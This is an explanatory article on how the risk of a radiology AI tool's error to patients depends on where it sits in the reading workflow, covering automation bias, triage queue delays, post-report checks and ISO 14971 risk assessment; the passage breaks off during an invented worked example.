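# How the risk of a radiology AI error depends on who checks it and when

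## From a wrong output to a harmed patient

Radiologists diagnose disease from medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Many now work with artificial intelligence (AI) software trained on large collections of past images to detect particular findings, such as a nodule in the lung, a bleed in the brain or a tumour in the breast. Both the software and radiologists make mistakes. How much a software mistake affects a patient depends on who else looks at the scan, what information they have when they look, and what happens to the patient next.

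A 65-year-old man had a chest radiograph (a plain chest X-ray) at a health checkup. Pathologists identified a 3 cm mass in the upper part of his right lung as an invasive adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023) describes an experiment at Seoul National University that later used his X-ray. A chest radiologist with 17 years of experience read it without software and marked the mass as cancer. In a second session, the same radiologist saw the X-ray with an AI result of "normal" and changed the reading to normal.

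Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) weakened this software on purpose by training it on only a tenth of the data. In *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, they split 30 readers into two groups and gave one group the weakened model and the other a model trained on the full data set. They did not tell the readers that there were two models. The films came from past patients, so the readers' answers did not affect anyone's treatment. In a working hospital, the same wrong output could affect a patient's care.

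If no radiologist reads the film, the software's output becomes the report, an arrangement called *autonomous reporting*. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a version for the United Kingdom in which the software issues the "normal" reports by itself and clinicians can ask for a radiologist's review. The man's doctor would receive a normal result and have little reason to ask. The cancer would keep growing until symptoms or another scan revealed it.

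If a radiologist reads the film with the AI result on screen, the outcome depends on whether the radiologist defers to it. A radiologist who keeps to the first impression sends the man for a CT scan, and the software's mistake does him no harm. The Seoul radiologist deferred. This is an instance of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or its failure to flag anything, against evidence one would otherwise have used. Such deference is not unusual. According to Lee and colleagues, readers with the weaker model changed their reading to follow it in 229 of 386 cases (59%), though that count includes both correct and incorrect advice.

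Now suppose that a radiologist has already reported the mass, and the software runs afterwards to look for anything the report left out. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* evaluated this kind of check at two centres. The software again outputs "normal", so no alert goes out, the report stands and the man gets his CT scan. The software's mistake would matter only if the radiologist had also missed the mass. It would then have failed to catch the radiologist's error, but the patient would be no worse off than without the software.

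Removing the software can also put patients at risk. In the same experiment, RSNA reported, a radiologist with 16 years of experience read a 71-year-old man's film as normal, then changed the reading to cancer after seeing the stronger model's mark low in the right lung. A CT scan showed a 6.8 cm mass.

To judge how dangerous a tool's error is, one must know at least whether anyone else reads the scan, whether they form a view before or after seeing the output, how often they correct the error, and which later step could still find the disease.

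### How a scan becomes a treatment decision

The steps after an image is read are easy to forget because the software is used during the reading. In England, a patient with a persistent cough usually starts with a general practitioner (GP), who requests a chest X-ray. A radiographer takes the image. A radiologist, or a radiographer with extra training, then writes a report on it, sometimes at an outside company that does part of the hospital's work. The report goes back to the GP, who decides whether to reassure the patient, repeat the X-ray, request a CT scan or refer the patient urgently to a specialist. If a CT scan points to cancer, a team of specialists from several disciplines reviews the case and considers further tests, often including a biopsy, before any treatment starts.

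HSSIB's *Missed detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays*, an investigation by England's health safety body, follows one patient from her first X-ray to her diagnosis. Tracey was 49 and had never smoked. In May 2019 her GP sent her for an X-ray because of a five-month cough. The first radiologist found nothing major but could not see the right border of the heart clearly, and asked for a side view. A second radiologist reported that view in June and found nothing significant. In January 2020 an emergency doctor, and then a third radiologist, looked at another X-ray and raised no concern. In February a CT scan that her GP had requested showed a probable tumour of about 4 cm and signs of spread through both lungs. A lung specialist told her that something had been visible on the earlier X-rays.

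Nobody disputes that all three radiologists were wrong, but two competent assessments of the harm differed widely. The hospital trust concluded that the delay had caused permanent, severe harm, since an earlier CT scan would probably have led to a diagnosis at an earlier stage. An independent lung cancer specialist consulted by HSSIB thought that the cancer had already spread by May 2019, that the delay had made minimal difference to her treatment, and that its main effect was that she had worse symptoms for longer.

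An *AI error* is an output of the tool that disagrees with the patient's true condition, whether or not anyone acts on it. *Harm* is injury or worse health that the patient suffers. A scan and a biopsy can establish an error, but establishing harm also requires knowing what would have happened without the error, which nobody can observe.

The difficulty remains with larger numbers of patients. In *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues (2021) reviewed the records of 2,129 lung cancer patients in Leeds who had a GP-requested X-ray in the year before diagnosis. The first X-ray report was negative for 17.7% of them. Those patients waited a median of 204 days from X-ray to diagnosis, compared with 43 days for the rest. Yet 33.5% of them had early-stage disease at diagnosis, compared with 29.0% of the patients whose X-ray had been positive, and their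 survival was no worse.

The five-month delay is well established, but its effect on survival is unclear. Big, advanced tumours are probably easier to see on an X-ray and are also more likely to kill, so the patients with positive films may have been sicker from the start. Among patients whose diagnosis took longer than six weeks, however, late-stage disease was more common in those with a negative first film (64.3%) than in those with a positive one (54.8%).

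A patient can also be harmed after a correct reading. *Investigation into failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings* (2019), published by the same safety body under its earlier name, HSIB, began with the case of a 76-year-old woman whose chest X-ray showed a possible lung cancer. Nobody followed up the finding, and perfect image-reading software would not have changed that. The cancer was eventually diagnosed, and she died just over two months later.

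### Counting errors

The standard measures of accuracy are all calculated from one table of four counts. Bradley, Hatton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms*, compared the written reports on 8,996 chest X-rays with the register of lung cancers that doctors diagnosed over the following year. The patients were over 50, had symptoms such as a cough or breathlessness, and had requested the X-ray themselves. The calculations are the same for software.

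| X-ray report | Lung cancer within a year | No lung cancer within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 86 (hits) | 867 (false alarms) | 953 |
| Negative | 28 (misses) | 8,015 (correct negatives) | 8,043 |
| Total | 114 | 8,882 | 8,996 |

A *miss*, or false negative, is disease that the reader or tool does not report. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is disease that the reader or tool reports but that is not there. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whose result is positive, here 86 of 114 (75.4%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whose result is negative, 8,015 of 8,882 (90.2%). *Prevalence* is the share of the group with the disease, 114 of 8,996 (1.3%). *Negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that are correct, 8,015 of 8,043 (99.7%).

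That last figure, the negative predictive value, is often quoted for tools that issue "normal" reports, but it can be misleading. These reports missed a quarter of the cancers. Marking every film "normal" would have missed all of them and still scored 98.7%, because only 1.3% of the patients had cancer. The figure also depends on how common disease is among a clinic's patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites studies in which between 1% and 20% of chest radiographs showed some abnormality. At a prevalence of 20%, with the same sensitivity and specificity as the Leeds reports, the negative predictive value would fall to about 94%. One negative report in 16 would then be wrong, compared with one in 287 in Leeds.

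The counts also depend on how researchers decide whether a patient had cancer at the time of the X-ray. Bradley and colleagues counted any lung cancer diagnosed within a year as present on the day of the X-ray. When they extended the window to two years, the number of cancers rose to 154 and sensitivity dropped to 63.0%, although the X-rays and reports were the same. Some of the tumours diagnosed later may not have existed when the X-ray was taken.

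Many studies avoid the problem by counting disagreements between two readers instead of errors. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, in a passage on human medicine, distinguishes a *discrepancy*, where two interpretations differ, from a diagnostic error, where an interpretation is wrong when judged against a proper reference standard. At the second reading of the Seoul film, the radiologist and the software agreed completely, so a count of discrepancies would have shown nothing wrong.

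The *catch rate* is the share of AI errors that a later check corrects before they affect care. It depends on the workflow, so it cannot come from a table like this one. If a tool misses 20 cancers and the radiologists who read the same films report 12 of them in time, the catch rate for misses is 60%. False alarms need a separate figure, because dismissing a mark on the screen is a different task from finding a tumour that the tool has not marked. The catch rate also depends on more than the radiologist's skill, since the Seoul radiologist had found the mass and still did not catch the error.

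### How often radiologists are wrong without AI

Human readers would not catch everything even if the software had no influence on them. DI Europe's *Radiology errors in focus*, a report on a session at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, gives an error rate of around 3–5% in live practice, even for experienced radiologists. *The practice of radiology needs to change*, an earlier opinion piece by Maskell, a past president of the Royal College of Radiologists, gave the same range for daily work and 20–30% for complex studies such as CT and MRI. Maskell estimated that at least a million of the roughly 40 million reports issued in England each year contain an error, and that most of these errors do no harm.

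The usual figure for lung cancer on chest X-rays is much worse. Hislop (2026), writing for HSSIB in *Making cancer care safer*, says that X-rays can miss around 20% of lung cancers. *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, a pooled analysis of primary care studies, found a sensitivity of 81%.

The two sets of figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The 28 misses in Leeds amount to 0.3% of all the X-rays and 25% of the cancers. The share of cancers is the relevant figure for judging whether a radiologist will catch a cancer that the software missed, and a general error rate of 3–5% greatly understates the risk of a miss. But it is only a rough guide, since the tumours that software misses may also be harder for people to find.

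Most discrepancies are minor. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants reviewed 993 CT and MRI examinations that trainees had reported overnight. They disagreed with 144 reports (14.5%), but judged only 56 discrepancies (5.6% of all examinations) serious enough to alter the patient's management. Fully trained radiologists disagree with each other less often. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* cites a 2014 review of 46 second-reading studies, which found discrepancies in 7.7% of examinations and major ones in 2.4%.

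Trained readers can miss a tumour that others see afterwards. They spend 20 to 30 seconds on an average chest X-ray. Research summarised by HSSIB attributes about 30% of missed lung cancers to readers whose eyes never settled on the right spot, and about 25% to readers who looked there but did not recognise anything. In the remaining 45%, the reader noticed the abnormality but judged it to be normal. The Seoul radiologist's second reading belongs in this last group, and the AI result came when the radiologist's judgement was still open to change.

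### Two readers and a tie-break

Breast screening has long had a formal safeguard against one reader's mistakes. European programmes usually practise *double reading*, in which two readers assess each mammogram. If both find it normal, the woman waits for her next routine invitation. If both find it suspicious, the programme *recalls* her for more images and perhaps a biopsy. If they disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, in which a third reader or a discussion decides. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. For them, the false alarm means worry and further tests, whereas a missed cancer delays diagnosis.

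Software can enter this system at more than one point. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, describes a design in which the software is an additional reader after two people have agreed not to recall a woman. An arbitrator then reviews her mammogram if the software flags it. If the software misses a tumour, the two human readers' decision not to recall her stands.

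The same review describes a design in which the software supports a single human reader, and a second person reads the mammogram only when the two disagree. If the software misses a tumour that the first reader spots, the miss is harmless because the disagreement brings in a colleague. If the first reader misses the tumour too, the mammogram doesn't get the second human reading that might have found it.

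## Where the tool sits in the workflow

The software in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* ran after radiologists had signed their reports. The paper cites Plesner and colleagues, who tested the same algorithm in a setup where it issues "normal" reports by itself. A tumour the algorithm misses is much more dangerous in that setup, because no radiologist has read the film.

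Hospitals can place a radiology AI tool at six points in the workflow. A *triage tool* analyses scans before anyone reads them and moves suspicious ones up the reading queue, leaving the diagnosis to a radiologist. In *concurrent reading*, the radiologist sees the AI output while reading the scan for the first time. In *reader-first review*, the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the output, then may revise it. When the tool is *one of two readers* in double reading, its result replaces one person's opinion. A *check after signing* compares the scan with the finished report and alerts someone if the report seems to leave out a finding. In *autonomous reporting*, no radiologist reads the scans that the tool reports as "normal".

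The last column of the table covers every scan the tool does not flag, from both healthy and ill patients, because staff cannot tell the two groups apart at the time.

| Position | If the tool misses disease | If the tool raises a false alarm | Who could notice the error | What happens to a scan with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | The scan waits longer | A scan with nothing urgent jumps the queue and others wait | The radiologist, when the scan's turn comes | Flagged scans overtake it, and a radiologist reads it later |
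| Concurrent reading | The radiologist may overlook or dismiss the disease | The radiologist spends time on it and may order a needless test | The same radiologist, with the output in view | The radiologist may take the missing flag as reassurance |
| Reader-first review | The radiologist may withdraw a correct finding | The radiologist may add a wrong finding | The radiologist, who can compare the output with a recorded opinion | The first opinion usually stands |
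| One of two readers | Nobody reports the disease if the human reader misses it too | A healthy patient's scan goes to arbitration and perhaps leads to a recall | The human reader, then an arbitrator if the two disagree | The human reader's opinion decides whether anyone looks again |
| Check after signing | A gap in the report stays there | Someone reviews a sound report | For a false alarm, the reviewer; for a miss, nobody until a later scan or symptoms | The report stands |
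| Autonomous reporting | The patient gets a false "normal" result | A radiologist reads a normal scan, as would have happened anyway | For a false alarm, that radiologist; for a miss, the patient or GP if symptoms persist | The "normal" report goes out |

In concurrent reading, only the radiologist can correct the tool, and its output may have influenced them. Reader-first review has the same weakness, but unlike concurrent reading, it records the radiologist's opinion before they see the output. An auditor can later find cases where a radiologist changed "cancer" to "normal" after seeing it.

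AI errors also slow the reading even when the radiologist gets the diagnosis right. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, which covers software for detecting bleeding in the brain, describes a study in which false alarms lengthened the median reading time by 1 minute 14 seconds and misses lengthened it by 1 minute 5 seconds. According to the review's summary of that study, the lost time may outweigh the benefit where bleeds are rare and there are many scans.

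When AI checks a scan after the radiologist has signed the report, a false alarm creates extra work, but a miss leaves the patient no worse off than without the check. In autonomous reporting, a false alarm creates almost no extra work because a radiologist would have read the scan anyway, but a miss may go undiscovered for months. A hospital using one algorithm for both jobs would therefore want it to flag anything doubtful when reporting autonomously and to require stronger evidence before flagging a scan after signing.

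An image may have no flag because the software could not process it or does not report that kind of finding. The software in the Dutch double-reading study could not process X-rays taken from front to back, the usual view at a bedside, and the study excluded them. It also could not raise an alert about some kinds of finding, such as wear in the spine. A tool for brain bleeds gives no warning about a brain tumour. In all these cases the radiologist is the only reader, even if the department's workflow diagram also includes the software.

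### What a triage miss costs

A triage tool changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans, so it affects how long each patient waits. It cannot cause a miss if the radiologist still reads every scan as carefully as before.

Suppose the 65-year-old man's X-ray from the Seoul experiment is tenth in a queue and each scan takes three minutes to read. Without the software, he would wait 27 minutes. If the software marks his X-ray as normal and flags the four scans just behind it, those four go to the front and he waits 39 minutes.

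Each of the four flagged scans waits 30 minutes less, and each of the ten scans they overtook waits 12 minutes longer. The 120 minutes saved equal the 120 minutes added, because reordering a queue only moves waiting time from some patients to others. That is a good exchange if the four patients have a condition in which half an hour matters. If three of the four flags are false alarms, 90 of the 120 minutes saved go to people who did not need them.

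Real queues also keep filling. An unflagged scan has to wait for everything that was ahead of it on arrival, plus every flagged scan that comes in while it waits. Call the average wait in a first-come, first-served queue *W*, the share of scans that the tool flags *f*, and the share of the time that the radiologist is busy *b*. The average wait for an unflagged scan is then

*W* / (1 − *f* × *b*)

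When an AI tool moves flagged scans ahead in the queue, the other scans wait longer, and the delay grows with the share of scans flagged. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, flagging one scan in five makes the rest wait 19% longer, and flagging half makes the rest wait 67% longer. Flagging more scans also reduces the time each flagged scan saves, because flagged scans have to queue behind each other. These figures follow from the formulas in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), assuming that one radiologist reads all the scans, every kind of scan takes equally long on average, and the radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one.

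The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first triage tool of this kind, for stroke, in 2018, according to *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). The agency has since cleared more than 87. Most look for a single condition, and a hospital may run several at once. To see how this affects other patients, Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA simulated a queue of brain scans with three dangerous conditions: a blocked artery and two types of bleeding. They gave the tools the average accuracy of products on the US market.

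Patients with the blocked artery or the one type of bleeding that had a tool waited less. Patients with the other type of bleeding, for which there was no tool, waited considerably longer. The software made no error in their cases, because it was not designed to find their condition. Their wait shortened when the bleeding tool produced more false alarms, because some of those false alarms were on their scans.

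The simulation assumed 30 minutes per scan and a single radiologist, whom the researchers chose to show the largest likely effects. They had no hospital data to confirm the results for several tools at once. They also wrote that they knew of no earlier work quantifying the delay to patients whom a tool moves down the queue, although a German group had simulated something similar five years earlier.

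*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) modelled the chest X-ray queue at a Hamburg university hospital from the hospital's records. The most urgent finding was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which can need treatment at once. In the model, AI triage cut the average time to a report for these patients from 80 minutes to 36. But the software missed 18% of the collapsed lungs, and those films moved towards the end of the queue. The longest time to a report rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, almost 20 hours. Normal films took 114 minutes on average, up from 80.

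A more sensitive setting, which missed only 5% of collapsed lungs, increased the longest time to 1,293 minutes. A rule that moved any film past a maximum waiting time straight to the front worked better. It reduced the longest time to 979 minutes and raised the average only slightly, to 38.5 minutes. A hospital that monitors only average waits would consider all of these versions successful and would not notice the patient who waited 20 hours.

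A triage tool can turn a timely diagnosis into a late one. Whether the delay harms the patient depends on the disease and the length of the queue. A twelve-minute delay could matter in a stroke. For a patient with a slow-growing lung tumour, the reading queue is a small part of a wait that lasts weeks.

### Waiting times in hospitals

Published results for the conditions that triage tools target are often impressive. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a hospital where the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites a study of cancer patients with unexpected blood clots in the lungs, in which the wait for a report fell from several days to 91 minutes. It also cites a more modest result for brain bleeds in emergency care, where the average report time fell from 75 minutes to 69. These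 figures describe the patients the tools were meant to help, and evidence on the scans that moved back in the queue is harder to find.

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then reported the same X-rays again at least four weeks later in an order set by software. In the first session, urgency made no significant difference to the time until a report was ready. In the second, the median time was 19 minutes for X-rays the software classed as critical, 53 minutes for urgent ones and 64 minutes for normal ones.

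The gap between urgent and normal films is small, probably because the software classed 42% of the films as urgent, and prioritizing almost half the queue does little to speed up those films. Only 28 films were critical, so the 19-minute figure is imprecise. It is also impossible to tell from the study how much triage delayed the normal films, because the radiologists also began using AI-drafted reports in the second session. The drafts sped up all reporting, so reports on normal films arrived much sooner than in the first session.

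The best evidence on whether faster reports help patients comes from a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs. The software moved suspicious films up the queue only on randomly chosen days. The median time to a report was 34 hours with prioritisation and 47 hours without. The slowest quarter of reports took at least 93 hours with prioritisation and 99 without, so the longest waits did not get longer overall.

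The faster reports made no detectable difference to how soon patients had a CT scan or a lung cancer diagnosis. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, though that included many scans unrelated to the X-ray. Among CT scans within two weeks of the X-ray, the median was 8 days in both. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference easily explained by chance. The researchers suspect that the reports did not arrive early enough to change anything, and that the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on them at once. In an earlier study by some of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

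If gaining 13 hours in the queue did little for these patients, losing a few hours probably does little harm. A later analysis of the 558 cancers in the trial supports this. The software had marked the X-rays of 55 of these patients as normal. For 22 of the 55, the human reader reported something abnormal, and the median time to diagnosis was 50 days, compared with 38 days when the reader and the software both found the X-ray abnormal. The difference was not statistically significant. For the other 33, the reader also called the X-ray normal, and the median time to diagnosis was 177 days.

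The two groups may have had different tumours, and a film counted as abnormal if the report mentioned any abnormality. Still, the large delay occurred when the human reader found nothing. For lung cancer, the defence of triage tools therefore depends on how well people read the unflagged films.

### Checking reports after signing

The Dutch double-reading study ran the software after the reports had been signed. It used 25,104 chest X-rays from 21,039 patients at a general hospital in Tilburg and a cancer centre in Amsterdam. One program analysed each image for findings that might need action, such as a nodule, a collapsed lung or a misplaced device. Another extracted the findings from the report. The system flagged an X-ray if the image analysis produced a finding that was absent from the report.

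The software flagged 5,289 of the X-rays (21.1%). A radiologist who worked for Oxipit, which sells the software, reviewed all the flagged X-rays and judged that 47 contained a missed finding of clinical importance. Radiologists at the two hospitals reviewed those 47 and confirmed 35, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. Of the 12 they rejected, seven showed nothing definite, three showed a known, unchanged finding, and two showed a finding that did not matter clinically.

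The 35 confirmed findings were 25 nodules or masses, six small collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. About half of the nodules measured at least 1 cm. One nodule was in a 63-year-old with ovarian cancer. A radiologist had reported the patient's X-ray as normal, but a CT scan confirmed a single spot in the lung, which was a metastasis, a tumour that had spread from the original cancer.

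An AI miss does little harm in this position, as the Seoul film showed, because the radiologist's report does not depend on the software. This holds only if radiologists read just as carefully when they know a check will follow. The study could not test that because the radiologists had signed their reports before the researchers ran the software.

False alarms created extra work for radiologists, who had to look at 151 flags for every confirmed finding. Some false alarms arose because the report was brief. In a sample of the flagged reports, 18% used general phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the text program could not match to a particular finding on the image.

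The outside radiologist still needed less than five hours for all 5,289, or about three seconds each. That is under nine minutes of reviewing for each finding that the hospitals later confirmed, which seems a good use of a radiologist's time. The review was this quick because the radiologist worked through the flags in one batch. Sending each flag back to the radiologist who wrote the report would have interrupted someone after one X-ray in five. In ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, Laurens Topff, the study's first author, says that chest X-rays take so little time to read that any needless interruption could slow a radiologist down, and that a check running in the background avoids this.

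Three seconds is also very little time to recognise a subtle tumour, particularly when 99% of flags are dismissed. The hospitals' radiologists reviewed only the 47 films that the outside radiologist passed on, so any real finding among the 5,242 dismissed films would have gone unnoticed. The 35 misses are therefore only the ones this chain of checks found, and the true number could be much higher.

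The check also misses errors in which a radiologist mentions a nodule in the report but wrongly calls it harmless. The text program and the image program both register a nodule, so no flag appears. The study had no data on what happened to the patients afterwards. One author was Oxipit's chief medical officer and another advised the company.

A tool with a narrower target can raise fewer false alarms. The Dutch paper cites Cavallo and colleagues, who looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans. Their system flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists amended the reports for 34 of them.

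Tests on artificial data can make such systems look better than they would in a hospital. In *Beyond the First Read*, Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) created misses by deleting one of the radiologists' markings from about 30% of the abnormal X-rays in a test set. Their tool found 78% of the deleted findings, and 44% of its flags were correct. In the Dutch hospitals, 0.7% of the flags led to a confirmed finding. The two systems and the standards for a correct flag differed, but much of the gap must come from how rare real omissions are, since even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when nearly every report is complete.

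### How one position turns into another

A department may install software for use at one point in the workflow and end up using it at another. A radiologist who is supposed to record an opinion first can open the AI result early, which turns reader-first review into concurrent reading. With triage tools, the change may happen without anyone breaking a rule.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs at a large US health system. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Other scans keep their place in the queue and get a grey marker. A radiologist who notices the marker knows the software's result before making a diagnosis, so the triage tool also works as a concurrent reader.

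The radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Most of the negative scans probably had no clot, so the high agreement on them doesn't show that radiologists were deferring to the software. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that their data fit either explanation.

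The English trial also used the software in two positions, to prioritise the queue and to mark the images. Only the prioritisation varied from day to day, and readers in both groups could see the marks. The trial therefore measured the effect of queue order among people already reading with AI. Woznitza and colleagues raise the concern that repeated false alarms could make readers less attentive to cancers on films that the software marks as normal.

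Suppose a radiologist has 60 X-rays left one evening, with the flagged ones at the top. She reads those carefully, and they include most of the serious findings. By the time she reaches the unflagged films, she is tired and the last 30 have all been normal. She opens each one, glances at it and signs. Although she has officially read every scan, in practice the software has cleared the bottom half of the list. A miss there has roughly the same consequences as in autonomous reporting, except that the report carries a radiologist's signature.

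None of these studies measured that behaviour directly, but the Singapore figures are compatible with it. With AI triage and drafted reports, the median time from opening a film in the "normal" class to signing the report fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. Readers usually spend 20 to 30 seconds on a chest X-ray. Much of the time saved may be typing time, because the software supplied a finished normal report. Sridharan and colleagues also suggest that radiologists could be readier to sign a report as normal when the AI result matches their own reading.

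In 47% of cases a radiologist removed at least one finding that the software had suggested, and in 3% a radiologist added one that it had not. The removals are some evidence that the radiologists stayed alert, since they show that people were checking for false alarms. Radiologists correct the software's misses by adding findings, but the 3% is hard to interpret. The software may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have stopped looking for what it missed. The study did not assess accuracy, so we can't tell which.

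## Calculating the risk of the same tool in different workflows

A hospital cannot work out the risk from the software's accuracy alone, because the consequences of a miss depend on where the tool is used in the workflow. According to *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), an AI system has no fixed risk, because the risk arises from using the system for a particular decision. Estimating that risk requires assessing how much weight the output carries beside other evidence, how likely and severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, and whether anyone could detect the error before the harm occurs.

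### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

Manufacturers of medical devices, including diagnostic software, assess risk with ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. So a fault that often causes bruises and one that very rarely kills someone may both need attention.

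The standard also distinguishes a *hazard*, which is a potential source of harm, from a *hazardous situation*, which is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. With a faulty machine, the hazard might be a bare live wire, the hazardous situation a nurse reaching past it, and the harm an electric shock.

Diagnostic software fits these terms less neatly because, as Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* points out, wrong information can injure someone only through a chain of causes. The word "normal" on a screen did not injure the 65-year-old man whose X-ray the Seoul researchers used. In a working hospital, the hazard would be his untreated cancer, the hazardous situation would be his going home with a reassuring report and no follow-up, and the harm would be the cancer spreading before anyone finds it.

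The probability of harm then has two parts. *P1* is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and *P2* is the probability that it leads to harm:

P(harm) = *P1* × *P2*

Not everyone uses this split. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (Van Vroonhoven, 2022), a guide by a specialist at the manufacturer Philips, calls it helpful but not mandatory. In a forum thread, *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), O'Leary calls it "pedagogical and not practical" and notes that it comes from an annex that creates no requirements.

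Deciding where *P1* ends can be difficult in practice. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) treats the false negative itself as the hazardous situation. If the software misses one cancer in every 1,000 scans, *P1* is then 0.001, and the radiologist's chance of correcting the miss belongs in *P2*. Another assessor might say that the hazardous situation begins when a wrong report leaves the department. If radiologists catch 40% of the software's misses, *P1* is then 0.0006, and *P2* covers only what happens afterwards. Both approaches give the same probability of harm if each counts the radiologist's check exactly once.

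Severity must be estimated separately from probability. Many manufacturers use a chart like the one van Vroonhoven describes, which plots severity, from minor to fatal, against probability, from improbable to frequent. The manufacturer decides which combinations are unacceptable, since ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk.

One hazardous situation can also lead to several kinds of harm, and van Vroonhoven advises assessing them separately. For Tracey, the patient in the English safety investigation, an assessor would list months of extra symptoms as one harm and a lost chance of earlier treatment as another. The first was much more probable than the second. An assessor who recorded only the worst outcome would leave out the harm that both sides in her case accepted.

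### Risk before and after safeguards

*Initial risk* is the risk before a manufacturer or hospital adds safeguards, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains afterwards. Van Vroonhoven lists three kinds of safeguard, from most to least preferred: a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible; a protective measure, such as a guard or an alarm; and information for the user, including warnings, instructions and training.

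A human check can be a stronger safeguard when the manufacturer builds it into the software than when it only gives an instruction in the manual. For example, a manufacturer that wants radiologists to form an opinion before they look at the AI result can design the software to withhold the result until they have recorded one. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer must verify that a safeguard works and check that it does not create new risks.

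England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards of its own that use the ideas of initial and residual risk. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that DCB0129 covers companies that make health software, while DCB0160 covers hospitals and other organisations that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions are 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both from 2018. The 2018 update extended both standards to cover medical devices.

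NHS England is reviewing both standards, and a public consultation closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England had earlier held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, and every group identified AI governance as a gap. Organisations must currently "have regard to" the standards, but changes in the law mean that future versions could carry a stronger duty to comply.

Under these standards, a company or hospital keeps a *hazard log*, a table that lists each hazard with its initial risk, safeguards and residual risk. The NHS template has a column for "existing controls", but the standards do not define the term. Safehand, a consultancy that trains people to use the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that organisations fill in the column in very different ways.

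Safehand counts normal clinical practice and professional training as existing controls, so a log that follows it would already account for the radiologist's reading in the initial risk. Another log might base the initial risk on the software's misses alone and list the radiologist's reading as a new safeguard. The second log would show a much larger reduction in risk, although both describe the same tool in the same department. Only their residual risks can be compared, provided neither log counts the radiologist's reading twice.

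### From an AI miss to a harmed patient

For a radiology tool, it helps to divide the probability further, so that each chance to catch a miss has its own term:

P(harm) = P(AI error) × P(reader does not catch it) × P(no later step catches it) × P(harm if uncaught)

Each term is conditional on the ones before it. The second term is one minus the rate at which the reader catches the AI's misses, and a radiologist's overall miss rate is only a rough estimate of it.

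The third term applies only to patients whose cancer both the software and the reader have missed. A GP might still request a CT scan for one of these patients because a cough persists, but may be less inclined to do so after receiving a "normal" report, and the estimate has to allow for that. The fourth term is the hardest to estimate and varies greatly between diseases.

The workflow mostly affects the second term. In autonomous reporting it is 1, because nobody else reads the scan. In concurrent reading and reader-first review, it depends on how often the reader rejects a wrong "normal". If the software runs only after signing, its misses add no risk, as long as radiologists read as carefully as they would without it.

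The formula covers only harm that begins with an AI error. A radiologist can also cause harm by rejecting a correct flag and missing a cancer that the software found. A comparison of workflows has to include both sources of harm.

### Ten thousand scans

The numbers in this example are invented. A department reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a serious disease. The software flags 90 of these and misses 10. A reader without software misses 15, including 3 of the 10 that the software misses. The reader would therefore find 7 of the software's misses, and the software would find 12 of the reader's.

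In concurrent reading, the reader catches only 4 of the software's 10 misses. The reader also accepts 97% of the 90 correct flags, wrongly rejecting the flags for an average of 2.7 patients. In reader-first review, the reader keeps their first opinion more often and catches all 7 of the misses they would have found alone. They then look at the flags and again accept 97% of the correct ones.

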